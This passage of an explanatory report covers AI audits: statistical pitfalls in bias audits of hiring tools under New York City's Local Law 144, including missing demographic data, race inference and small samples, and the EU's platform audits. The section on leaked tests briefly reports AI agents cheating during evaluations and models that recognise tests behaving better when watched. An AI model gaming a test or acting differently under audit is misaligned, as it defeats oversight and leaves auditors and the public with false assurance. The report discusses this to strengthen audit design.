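| The 60 selected were men and the 240 rejected were women | 180/460 = 39.1% | 72/540 = 13.3% | 0.34 |
| The 60 selected were women and the 240 rejected were men | 120/640 = 18.8% | 132/360 = 36.7% | 1.96 |

In the second case, men are the disadvantaged group, with an impact ratio of 0.51. Neither extreme is likely, but the records do not rule out either one, so an auditor cannot tell from the data alone whether the tool met a threshold of 0.80.

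The tool selected 20% of the applicants who left the sex question blank and 27% of those who answered it, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. The two groups therefore probably differ in some way, so the auditor should not assume that leaving out the applicants who didn't answer is harmless.

The auditor can also work out what would have to be true for the tool to pass. If half of the 300 were women, the ratio would reach 0.80 only if at least 28 of the 60 selected were women. The employer and the auditor can then debate whether that number is plausible, which is easier than debating a range from 0.34 to 1.96.

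Missing data of this kind is normal. In 83% of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues examined, some applicants' race or sex was missing, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the known ones. For each group, the researchers calculated the lowest and highest possible selection rates by assuming that all the unknown applicants belonged to it:

lowest rate = selected / (applicants + unknown)

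highest rate = (selected + unknown) / (applicants + unknown)

The researchers then divided by the reported rate of the most-selected group. By this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.80. If the unknown applicants were spread across groups in the same proportions as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. They present the wider bounds as a demonstration, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one group.

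For the example above, their formula gives a range of 0.40 to 2.07. This differs from the true limits because the formula holds the men's rate fixed and leaves out how many unknown applicants the tool selected. The city requires employers to publish the number of unknown applicants, but not how many of them the tool selected. If employers also published that figure, any reader could calculate the exact range for men and women.

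### Asking applicants again

The most direct remedy is to ask the 300 applicants. Suppose 200 reply, 110 men and 90 women, and the tool had selected 22 of the men and 18 of the women. The ratio for known applicants is now 0.83, and the possible range shrinks from 0.34–1.96 to 0.63–1.11, though the auditor still can't be certain that the tool passed.

Surveys have their own bias because some people are less likely to answer. Someone who suspects a company of discrimination may refuse to tell it her ethnicity, and rejected applicants have little reason to answer its emails. It is better to ask everyone when they apply and explain why. Some people will still decline, so even after a good survey, the auditor should calculate the range of results that are possible given the missing answers.

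### Inferring groups from names and addresses

US lenders generally may not ask applicants for car loans or credit cards about their race, so regulators have had to estimate it. The usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines the racial make-up of people with a given surname with where each group lives:

chance of belonging to a group ∝ (group's share of people with that surname) × (share of the group that lives in that area)

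Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 1 in 10,000 of all members of A and 3 in 10,000 of all members of B. Multiplying 60% by 1 and 40% by 3 gives 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B, so the applicant has a one-third chance of belonging to A and a two-thirds chance of belonging to B. The method assumes that surname and address are unrelated within each group, which is doubtful because relatives often live near each other.

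BISG estimates can have serious consequences. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used them in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans to minority borrowers.

Even a fairly accurate method of inferring race can hide a disparity. Suppose a tool selects 30% of white applicants and 22.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.75. Suppose also that 25% of the people the method labels Black are white, and 5% of those it labels white are Black. If the labelling errors are unrelated to selection, the measured selection rates are about 29.6% for white applicants and 24.4% for Black applicants. The measured ratio is then 0.82, so the tool appears to meet the four-fifths (0.8) threshold even though its true ratio is below it.

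*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) shows mathematically how such mixing shrinks differences between groups in a regression, even when most labels are right. But errors that depend on income or neighbourhood can have the opposite effect. If the method identifies Black applicants mainly in poor, segregated areas, and applicants from those areas do worse for other reasons, the measured gap will be too large. Using local car-insurance prices and North Carolina voters' self-reported race, the researchers found that inferred race could make a disparity look smaller or larger.

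Earlier studies also disagree about the direction of the error. Two studies of mortgages found that using inferred race exaggerated disparities, while a study of loan approvals found that it understated them. *STRATA* (2025), which proposes another way to infer race, cites research on small-business lending in which such errors distorted the measured approval gaps by up to 43%. Because the error varies, an auditor cannot simply add a standard correction.

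An auditor can improve the estimates by keeping each person's group probabilities instead of assigning the person to the most likely group. According to *ℓBISG* (2026), probabilities can give unbiased estimates where fixed labels would not, if suitable assumptions hold. One method it describes assumes that, among people of the same race in the same area, the outcome does not depend on the name. That is reasonable if the vendor removes names before the model processes an application. The assumption fails if the tool's output depends on names, which is one of the faults the auditor is looking for.

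### Bounds that need fewer assumptions

The auditor can also use names and addresses to narrow the range of possible results without guessing anyone's group. Suppose 100 applicants come from a neighbourhood, census data indicate that 80 of them are Black, and the tool selects 30 of the 100. Only 20 applicants are not Black, so between 10 and 30 of those selected are Black. The selection rate for Black applicants is therefore between 12.5% (10/80) and 37.5% (30/80). If 98 of the 100 were Black, the range would be only 28.6% to 30.6%.

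*Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) extends this reasoning to whole populations and several measures of fairness. It proves that, except under unrealistically strong conditions, data of this kind can identify only a range of possible disparities. It also shows how to calculate the narrowest range certain to include the true value, apart from sampling error.

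One test used 14,903 US mortgage applications for which the applicants' race was known. Using only county, income or both, the researchers calculated ranges for the gap in approval rates between each racial group and the others. Every range included the true gap, but the ranges were wide and none ruled out a gap of zero. The data had no surnames, so an auditor with names and full addresses might do better.

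A single number depends on assumptions that the auditor often cannot check, though a company may be disappointed to pay for a wide range and prefer a method that produces one number. The most useful report would give the range first, then any narrower estimate with the assumption behind it.

New York's ban on inferred demographic data is reasonable because the errors can be large and the method labels people without asking them. But DCWP points employers that never collected demographic data to test data, which may not involve any real applicants. Such an employer would probably learn more from a separate analysis of its own applicants, with bounds that reflect the uncertainty, than from an official audit using invented ones.

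### Sensitive data under EU law

European employers often have no ethnicity data because EU law gives special protection to information about ethnicity, health, religion and sexual orientation. Data on gender does not have this protection.

The EU AI Act makes an exception for detecting and correcting bias. It originally covered only providers of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendments moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers and to other AI systems and models, so both the vendor and the employer can use it. The processing must be strictly necessary, which means, among other things, that synthetic or anonymous data would not be enough. The company must restrict access and reuse, record why it needs the data, and delete them when the bias is corrected or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

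The company also isn't allowed to pass data collected under this exception to other parties, which complicates a third-party audit. The company can instead run the auditor's program itself and hand over only the totals. The exception doesn't oblige anyone to state their ethnicity, so blank answers remain a problem.

### Invented and borrowed data

Pairs of synthetic applications that differ only in a name or a career break can show whether the tool reacts to that detail. But synthetic applications cannot show how many women the tool rejected last year, because that depends on who actually applied, for which jobs and with what experience. If a generative model writes the applications by imitating past ones, they will have the same gaps as those records.

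Some New York audits had an even weaker basis. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16% of audit reports used test data. In some of these, the auditors had generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so any difference between groups was due to chance and not evidence about the tool. Other test data gave every group exactly the same selection rate, which is not evidence about the tool either.

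Real data can also mislead if they come from other employers. The city lets several employers pool their records for one audit, even if they hire for different kinds of jobs. Suppose the other employers have 5,000 men and 5,000 women, with selection rates of 50% and 48%. The employer in the example adds 300 men and 300 women, with rates of 30% and 18%. Its own ratio is 0.60, but the pooled ratio is 0.95. The auditor should report each employer's result separately wherever there are enough applicants.

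The mix of jobs can have the same effect. Suppose a tool selects 20% of men for every job, but 20% of women for office jobs and 12% for warehouse jobs. On a test set in which 80% of applications are for office jobs, the impact ratio is 0.92. At an employer where 80% are for warehouse jobs, it is 0.68. If the auditor knows the employer's mix, it can reweight the test results and get the right answer. But reweighting only corrects differences that someone has measured. It will not help if real applications contain spelling mistakes and scanned pages and the test set does not.

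Before relying on any test set, the auditor should compare it with a random sample of live applications. The comparison should cover at least length, language, file format, type of job and level of experience.

### How little a small sample can prove

If an auditor runs 300 independent tests and the tool never fails, its true failure rate could still be close to 1%. With a failure rate of *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean result at 95% confidence:

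p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

| Tests without a failure | Failure rates excluded with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 30 | Above about 10% |
| 300 | Above about 1% |
| 3,000 | Above about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | Above about 0.01% |

A 1% failure rate may be tolerable for a tool that formats CVs, but at that rate a safeguard that handles a million dangerous requests a year would fail 10,000 times.

The tests must also be independent. If the auditor writes 30 scenarios and rewords each one ten times, the ten versions may succeed or fail together. If they do, the 300 tests provide little more information than 30 would, and finding no failures rules out only failure rates above about 10%.

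Impact ratios have a margin of error as well. In the example above, suppose all the applicants were known: 120 of 400 men selected and 72 of 300 women. A common approximation for the 95% range is:

ratio × e^(±1.96s), where s = √[(1 − 0.30)/120 + (1 − 0.24)/72] ≈ 0.128

The range is 0.62 to 1.03. If the auditor wants to know how the tool treats applicants in general, not just last year's, the result is compatible with either a serious disparity or none. Missing data adds further uncertainty, which the usual margin of error does not include.

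Impact ratios are less reliable for small groups. In the first example in DCWP's final rule, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, giving them an impact ratio of 0.79. One more selection would raise it to 0.90. The auditor may leave this group out because it makes up less than 2% of the data, but a percentage is a poor test of whether a group is too small. An auditor with data on 100,000 applicants could omit a group of 1,999, which is large enough for a fairly precise rate. The same rule requires the auditor to include a group of four among the 168 applicants in the city's second example.

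A very small group can also distort other groups' results. In that second example, three of the four Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander men score above the median, so their rate of 75% ties for the highest. If the fourth had also scored above the median, their rate would have been 100%, and the impact ratio for white men would have fallen from 0.47 to 0.35 with no change in how the tool scored white men.

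Repeating an audit can change which group appears worst off. Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, reran audits of prediction models on US census data with complete information about race and sex. The reruns differed only in a random starting number, which also affected which records they used. In about 58% of comparisons, a different combination of race and sex had the lowest accuracy. Because a single audit may name the worst-off group by chance, Tomar wants auditors to publish how much each result changes when they repeat the audit.

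### Leaked tests and models that recognise them

The 300-test calculation assumes that the model treats test questions like any others. If the questions were in its training data, a correct answer may only show that it memorized the answer. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming test, after finding that leading models could reproduce some reference solutions from memory. It also found that many problems had faulty checks that rejected correct programs, so memorization raised scores while the faulty checks lowered them.

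An AI agent can also try to cheat during the test, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Keeping the questions out of the training data would not have prevented that.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with customers. Goyal and colleagues, writing in November 2026, cite models' awareness of evaluations as a reason to study whether audit evidence is genuine. Transluce found in August that frontier models adapt to the person they think they are talking to, so they may also behave differently with someone they think is an auditor.

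Suppose a model recognises 90% of an auditor's 300 tests as tests and always behaves well when it does. Only about 30 tests then provide any information about its normal behaviour, so a clean result excludes failure rates above about 10%, rather than 1%. The auditor cannot tell which 30 they were, and would need about 3,000 tests of the same kind to make up the loss.

It is better to make the tests harder to recognise. The auditor can write new questions for each audit, keep them secret, and base them on real requests with personal details removed. If the model does much better on published questions than on new ones of equal difficulty, the published ones have probably leaked. For the hiring tool, the auditor could send fake applications through the ordinary website, as long as someone removes the fake ones before they take a real applicant's place.

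### What the auditor reports

Accountants have standard categories for reporting that something is wrong or missing. ISAE 3000, the main international standard for assurance work outside financial accounts, uses similar categories, so an AI auditor can adopt them.

| Report | When it is appropriate | In the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified opinion | The evidence is sufficient and the criteria are met | Complete records show an impact ratio of at least 0.80 for every group |
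| Qualified opinion | There is a material fault or gap, but only in part of what the audit covers | Results for warehouse and office jobs are sound, but the records for interns are missing |
| Adverse opinion | Sufficient evidence shows a failure that undermines the conclusion as a whole | Complete records show a ratio of 0.60 for women across most jobs |
| Disclaimer of opinion | So much evidence is missing that the auditor cannot reach a conclusion | Sex is unknown for 300 of 1,000 applicants, and the ratio could be anywhere from 0.34 to 1.96 |
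| Withdrawal | The company blocks essential evidence, or the auditor can no longer trust what it provides | The vendor refuses to release any scores, or gives the auditor altered logs |

An adverse opinion requires evidence that the tool failed. A disclaimer means the auditor doesn't know whether the tool failed, and a company should not be able to present it as "no problems found". The auditor can prevent this by stating the reason for the disclaimer and the range of possible results in the first paragraph.

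An auditor chooses between a qualified opinion and a disclaimer based on how much of the conclusion the gap affects. If the audit also covered career breaks and recruiters' use of the scores, the auditor could give an opinion on those subjects and decline to give one on sex. If the audit covered only sex, the auditor would have little left to give an opinion on.

An auditor that withdraws protects its reputation but can leave everyone else worse informed, because the company can quietly hire another firm and applicants may never learn that the first one left. The engagement letter should therefore let the auditor say publicly that it has withdrawn and why. Where the law requires an audit, a disclaimer that describes the refusal will often be more useful than a resignation.

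### When withheld evidence counts against a company

Courts sometimes presume that missing evidence would have harmed the side that withheld or destroyed it, which is called an adverse inference. Judges use it cautiously. In US federal civil cases, when a party has permanently lost electronic records it should have kept, a judge must find that the party meant to deprive the other side of them before telling a jury to presume the records were unfavorable to that party.

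An auditor cannot compel witnesses or hold a trial, so it should be at least as careful. An adverse inference seems justified if all of these are true:

- The company has the evidence, or destroyed it when it knew that an auditor or court would need it.
- The evidence bears directly on one of the audit's criteria.
- The auditor asked for it specifically and in writing, and gave the company time to respond.
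- The auditor offered a way to protect secrets, such as reading the material on the company's premises.
- The company has no credible innocent explanation and offers no adequate substitute.

OpenAI said that nobody, including its own researchers, could query the main model in the Hugging Face investigation. If so, the lack of access limited the findings but was not evidence of concealment. Similarly, a small vendor that never kept logs because nobody told it to may have broken a record-keeping rule, but the missing logs give the auditor little reason to suspect fraud.

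If the hiring-tool vendor refuses to show its model supplier's invoices, the auditor may reasonably infer that they do not support the vendor's claim to have used the same model all year. The vendor has the invoices, they would show whether it had switched to a cheaper model, and the auditor could read them in the vendor's office without copying anything.

The auditor should infer nothing beyond that claim. Hiding a change of model does not prove that the new model discriminated against women, and the auditor should not publish an impact ratio based on suspicion. The audit's criteria can place the burden of proof on the vendor. If they require the vendor to show which model scored each application, a vendor that refuses has failed that criterion, and the auditor does not have to guess its motives.

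## What legally required audits have delivered

Under New York City's law on hiring tools, Local Law 144, an employer that publishes no audit doesn't have to explain why, and outsiders can't tell whether it needed one. Even so, the law has produced more evidence about compulsory AI audits than any other. The city has enforced it since July 2023, and university researchers, civil-liberties lawyers and state auditors have examined the results. The other main source of evidence is the audits of large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act.

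### How many employers published an audit

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues describe how 155 Cornell University students searched 391 employers' websites in October and November 2023. The students behaved like determined job seekers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer, including its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles. They looked for a summary of the yearly bias audit and a notice telling applicants about the tool, both of which the law requires employers to provide.

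| Employers | Searched | Audit found | Notice found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without open jobs there | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had published both. The students found the search frustrating. Audits were in website footers, careers FAQs and downloadable files, often among privacy notices and diversity statements that looked similar. When the researchers later wrote to the employers, two supplied audits that the students had missed. The students would also have missed any notice that an employer sends only after someone applies. The sample was mostly employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouse or restaurant jobs.

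Gerchick and colleagues searched for much longer, spending hundreds of hours between July 2023 and early November 2024 collecting every audit they could find. They found 44 reports from 31 employers and vendors, containing 116 audits that each covered one tool and one type of position. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had published an audit, although an industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to manage applications. Much of that software falls outside the law, so the gap isn't a measure of lawbreaking.

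### Why a missing audit proves nothing

A tool needs an audit only if it "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer does one of three things:

- It relies on the tool's output alone.
- It gives the output more weight than any other factor.
- It uses the output to overrule another conclusion, including a person's.

Two employers could therefore rent the same hiring tool and have different duties. An employer that tells its recruiters to follow the score needs an audit, but one that tells them to weigh the score equally with the CV doesn't, even if its recruiters hardly ever disagree with the score. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, and applicants have no formal way to challenge that decision.

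Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for cases where an outsider finds no audit but cannot conclude that the employer broke the law. They list seven possible explanations, including that the employer uses no such tool, or that it audited the tool and decided to hide the result. Of the 26 employers that answered their letters, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

The city kept the narrow definition after hearing objections to it. *Auditing Work* analysed the 46 public comments on the last draft of the rules. Civil-society groups often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, arguing that employers would use it to declare themselves exempt, while companies wanted to keep it. Auditors who knew how the law was drafted also described lobbying by vendors and large employers to weaken the law.

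Covered employers also have a reason not to publish their audit results. The law sets no minimum impact ratio and doesn't require anyone to fix a biased tool, but a published ratio of 0.70 could help a rejected applicant sue under other laws. The city can fine an employer up to $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. As an invented example, suppose an employer with a poor result has a 1% chance of that fine if it doesn't publish and a 5% chance of a $1 million lawsuit if it does. Its expected cost is about $5,500 if it doesn't publish and $50,000 if it does. The chance of a fine would have to exceed about 9% for publishing to be cheaper. The maximum fine may be higher, since the law doesn't specify whether violations are counted per tool, per applicant or per vacancy.

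Some evidence suggests that employers hide audit results. Wright and colleagues report that several audit firms had clients who paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. They also found one employer that had taken down an audit showing impact ratios below 0.80 in two categories. Its reason is unknown, and it may have stopped using the tool.

### What the published audits show

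Wright and colleagues found 13 distinct reports with 386 impact ratios, nine of which were below 0.80. Gerchick and colleagues studied a larger, later collection and found at least one ratio below 0.80 in 53% of audits. These results are more similar than they appear, because each audit contains many ratios and needs only one below 0.80 to count toward the 53%. If an audit had 20 ratios and each independently had a 9-in-386 chance of being below 0.80, about 38% of audits would include at least one.

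All the low ratios in the larger collection came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. In 41% of the result sets with a low ratio, the rate for a group of non-white applicants was less than four-fifths of the rate for a white group. The rest showed no clear pattern.

Neither study can show how fair the hiring tools used in New York are, because employers with good results had more reason to publish. Missing demographic data also makes the published ratios less reliable.

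Readers may not be able to tell which employer's hiring an audit covers. Gerchick and colleagues found identical results in audits of HireVue tools posted by different companies, including JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington. The companies could have pooled their data, which the rules allow, but the researchers could not confirm this. A JetBlue applicant would learn little from such an audit about how JetBlue itself uses the tool.

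Many reports also left out basic facts. In 86% of audits, the researchers could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, although the law requires it. In 62%, they could not tell which jobs the tool was for.

Some companies nevertheless made broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the public version apparently didn't include the number of applicants in each group. One auditor said tools had "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which that auditor failed a tool on anything.

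### Auditors depend on the vendor's data

*Auditing Work* draws on 17 interviews with auditors and other experts, conducted between July 2023 and January 2024. One interviewee did not allow the researchers to quote the interview. The researchers sent 42 invitations, and some auditors with published audits declined. Those who agreed may have been more conscientious or more annoyed than is typical.

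Employers must have an audit, but vendors often hold the data. Some auditors said they couldn't get the data because of non-disclosure agreements between vendors and employers. One auditor called the vendor the only adversary in the process and described being "kind of aggressive" to get what the audit needed. The city chose not to regulate vendors partly because most are based elsewhere.

Employers' own data were often no better. Some clients had never recorded applicants' sex or ethnicity and believed this made bias impossible. One assumed half its applicants were women because about half of Americans are. Auditors also said people in the field still guessed applicants' demographic groups from their names, even though the city forbids this.

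Auditors have a lot of freedom in choosing which records to use. One interviewee said that the guidance hardly mentions sampling and that an auditor acting in bad faith could easily pick applicants who would produce excellent results, but denied ever doing so. Readers of the published tables couldn't detect this kind of selection.

The interviewees also disagreed about what an independent auditor may do. Some sold advice alongside their audits, while others thought an auditor should only assess. Two said that broader responsible AI work for clients paid better than the audit itself. Some employers had used another of their own departments as the "independent" auditor, which is a first-party review by the usual definition.

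### One problem or seventeen

DCWP, the city department that enforces the law, relies mainly on complaints to find violations. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published a report in December 2025. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller's staff interviewed officials, read procedures, made test calls to the city's 311 helpline and rechecked the department's own review of 32 companies. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells bias audits and produced a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' collection, including those with the identical HireVue results.

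Three-quarters of the test calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

The department had treated the small number of complaints as fairly reassuring. Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told a City Council committee that the department had not received a significant number and would continue its "education-first approach". The test calls suggest another explanation for the low number. Applicants are also unlikely to complain about a tool if nobody has told them about it.

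The department reviewed the 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations, involving the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. The department had not used its own "Enforcement Workbook" for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, which had agreed to help.

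These 17 were potential violations that nobody had fully investigated, and some companies may have had several. More importantly, the Comptroller checked companies that researchers had listed because they had published audits. The review therefore found problems among employers that had at least tried to comply, and it could not estimate how many others should have published an audit but didn't.

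The Comptroller concluded that the department could investigate on its own initiative but rarely did. Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave it no such power. The Comptroller's view is more convincing, since the department had reviewed 32 companies without waiting for complaints.

Mayuga testified that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and that the city had given it no new resources for the law. This partly excuses the department. The Comptroller's findings don't contradict her testimony, but they suggest that the department made poor use of the help it had.

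### What the city has changed since

The department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. According to Timko and Schmidt, it promised clearer instructions for complaints, staff training, better tracking, checks that employers renew their audits, and more interviews and demonstrations of tools.

It refused to study why complaints were so rare, set up a process to find violations that no one had complained about, or fully investigate the 17 possible violations. It argued that its resources were limited and that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance. But the measures it refused were the most likely to produce such evidence, because complaints will seldom expose an employer that publishes nothing.

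On its web page about the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, DCWP invites complaints about employers that skip the audit, fail to post its results or fail to give notice. The only educational events listed there took place in May 2023, before enforcement began.

The department has changed more than its rules have. Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became commissioner in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department now has more money and staff and a new research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* says Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such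 tools affect employees.

All this makes stricter enforcement more likely, but the department does not appear to have announced any fine under Local Law 144 by early December 2026. The rules still let employers decide whether the law covers them, and even with more investigators, examining each employer's reasons would take time.

According to Cunningham and Witt's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026), Connecticut's new law draws on New York's but from October 2027 will require notices instead of bias audits. Courts there may still consider testing in discrimination cases.

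### Audits of online platforms in the EU

Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission designates the platforms and search engines that are large enough to need an audit, so a company can't quietly exempt itself. The retailer Zalando disputed its designation and lost in the EU's General Court in September 2025, after both sides had argued the case in public.

The platform chooses and pays its auditor, as in New York. But the auditor may not sell the platform other services on the audited matters in the year before or after the audit, and the fee may not depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises.

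The auditor's conclusion on each legal duty can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. If the auditor can't reach a conclusion, the report must explain why. The platform then has a month to state how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not following them. It must publish the audit report and this response within three months of receiving the report.

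The first reports came out in late 2024. Large accounting firms did much of the auditing. EY audited Google's and Meta's services, and KPMG audited TikTok. The consulting firm FTI audited X, and Holistic AI, one of the two most frequent auditors in New York, audited Wikipedia. *Auditing Work* found that management consultancies that offered audits under the EU law were not doing New York's bias audits at the time.

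Several large platforms received negative overall opinions. This is some evidence that auditors will criticise the companies that pay them, at least when the law requires a conclusion on every duty, but it does not show that they criticised them enough. A negative opinion may also be less serious than it seems, since a platform can receive one for failing a single duty out of dozens.

Some auditors gave no conclusion on duties that the Commission was already investigating. This was understandable, because a private firm's verdict could conflict with the regulator's, but it meant that readers learned least about the most disputed subjects.

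Other duties are hard to audit because the law uses words such as "timely" and "diligent", which someone has to define before an auditor can test them. If the platform defines them, a positive conclusion shows only that the platform met its own standard. Audits of a safety framework written by the developer itself have the same weakness.

### What the Commission did

The Commission's best-known cases did not start with an audit. It opened its investigation of X in December 2023, almost a year before the first audit reports appeared. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its paid "verified" badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data.

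TikTok changed a product even sooner, also before any audit report had been published. In 2024 the Commission investigated a TikTok Lite scheme that rewarded users for watching videos, and that August TikTok promised to withdraw it permanently from the EU.

Later audits could still help the Commission, for instance by showing whether a platform had kept a promise. But the threat of a fine had already produced changes that can't be credited to the audits.

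### What platform audits reveal about AI

The audits cover duties that apply to the AI systems platforms use to recommend posts, choose advertisements and remove illegal content, and to a chatbot built into a designated platform. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding features of the chatbot Grok, which people had used to make sexualised images of real people. The case shows that the Act can apply to a generative AI product, although the action again came from the Commission.

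A chatbot can also qualify on its own if it works as a search engine. OpenAI reported in 2025 that ChatGPT's search function had about 120 million monthly users in the EU, well above the 45 million threshold.

The Act applies much less to foundation models sold to other companies or to products with few users. LinkedIn is a designated platform, so its auditor checks compliance with the duties that apply to its recommendation systems, but would have no reason to test a screening tool that an employer rents from another company.

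The platform audits are therefore better evidence about how to organise compulsory audits than about how to test AI. Illinois's system will be closer to the EU's than to New York's, because fixed thresholds determine which developers it covers. But Illinois did not adopt the EU's requirement to answer the auditor's recommendations within a month.

### The two regimes compared

| | New York City | Digital Services Act |
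|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether the law applies | Employer | Commission, from user numbers |
| What the auditor examines | Selection or scoring rates by sex and by race or ethnicity | Compliance with each legal duty, including risk assessment |
| Can the company fail? | No, since there is no minimum impact ratio | Yes, on any duty |
| Required response to a bad result | None | Follow the recommendations or justify not doing so |
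| Who receives the report | Anyone who finds the summary on the employer's website | Commission, national regulator and the public |
| How the regulator finds violations | Mostly through complaints | Own investigations, complaints and reports from platforms |
| Maximum fine | $1,500 per violation per day | 6% of worldwide yearly turnover |

New York's audit has the advantage of measuring what happened to people, so readers can compare two tools' impact ratios, at least roughly. By contrast, a positive conclusion that a platform assessed its risks doesn't show whether fewer users were harmed.

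The EU's approach also depends on having few companies to supervise. The Commission can follow roughly two dozen platforms closely, but no city department could do the same for every employer in New York. The law there would have to make it easier to tell what it means when an employer publishes no audit.

### Did the audited systems improve?

There is good evidence that some audits took place, but almost none that they made hiring fairer. Comparing a tool's results from one year to the next would be a first step, but when Gerchick and colleagues tried this, they found a 2024 report for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the later reports seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. Others added newer records to old ones, and it was seldom clear from the reports whether the tool had changed. A higher impact ratio could therefore reflect a better tool, different applicants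 or a different choice of data.

Wright and colleagues found one clear change in behaviour. An employer told them it had stopped using automated hiring tools for jobs in New York City, though it still used them elsewhere. This removed any bias the tool had from those decisions, but the recruiters who replaced it may have been more or less biased, and no law requires the employer to publish the recruiters' impact ratios.

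A better study would send matched pairs of applications to employers in New York and in a similar city without an audit law, before and after New York's law took effect. If the gap between groups shrank more in New York, the law would be a plausible cause. Researchers can no longer collect the "before" results for New York, but they could in another city or state before its own law begins.

The EU evidence also doesn't show what effect the audits had. TikTok withdrew a product and the Commission fined X, but both cases came from investigations. To measure the audits' effect, someone would have to look at how platforms responded to individual recommendations, what they then changed in the service, and whether those changes helped users. Counting the recommendations a platform accepted would show only what it agreed to do.

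### In defence of the New York law

Most of the auditors interviewed in *Auditing Work* liked the purpose of the law but thought it worked poorly. One called it "the first pancake", which usually turns out badly but makes the next ones better.

A stronger defence of the law is that published audits let outsiders find its faults. Gerchick and colleagues could recalculate results and discover missing data only because companies had posted their tables. They then released the combined data publicly. The Comptroller's sample of 32 companies also came from lists that Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled. If the audits had not been published, the department's finding of one problem might have gone unchallenged. California's AB 1405 does not provide for this kind of check, because its auditors report only to the company they audit.

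The law may also have helped inside companies. One auditor said audits gave clients a single document describing their AI system and a common language for discussing it. Wright and colleagues think the law is most likely to work by making employers pause, measure their results and ask whether they need the tool. This is plausible, but the evidence comes mainly from people who sell audits and from a few employers' own statements.

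The law could be changed and still deliver these benefits. Wright and colleagues propose defining covered tools by their purpose, so that any tool that scores or ranks applicants would need an audit, no matter how much weight the employer claims to give it. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to send every audit to the regulator, which would keep a public archive. Some companies now post each new audit at the same web address as the last one, so the old results disappear.

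Protection from lawsuits might persuade more employers to publish poor results, but it would be unfair to applicants if it also protected employers that knowingly kept using a biased tool. A simpler step would be to require every large employer to declare each year whether it uses software to score or rank applicants. The department could then fine employers that didn't file, without first having to prove which tools they use.
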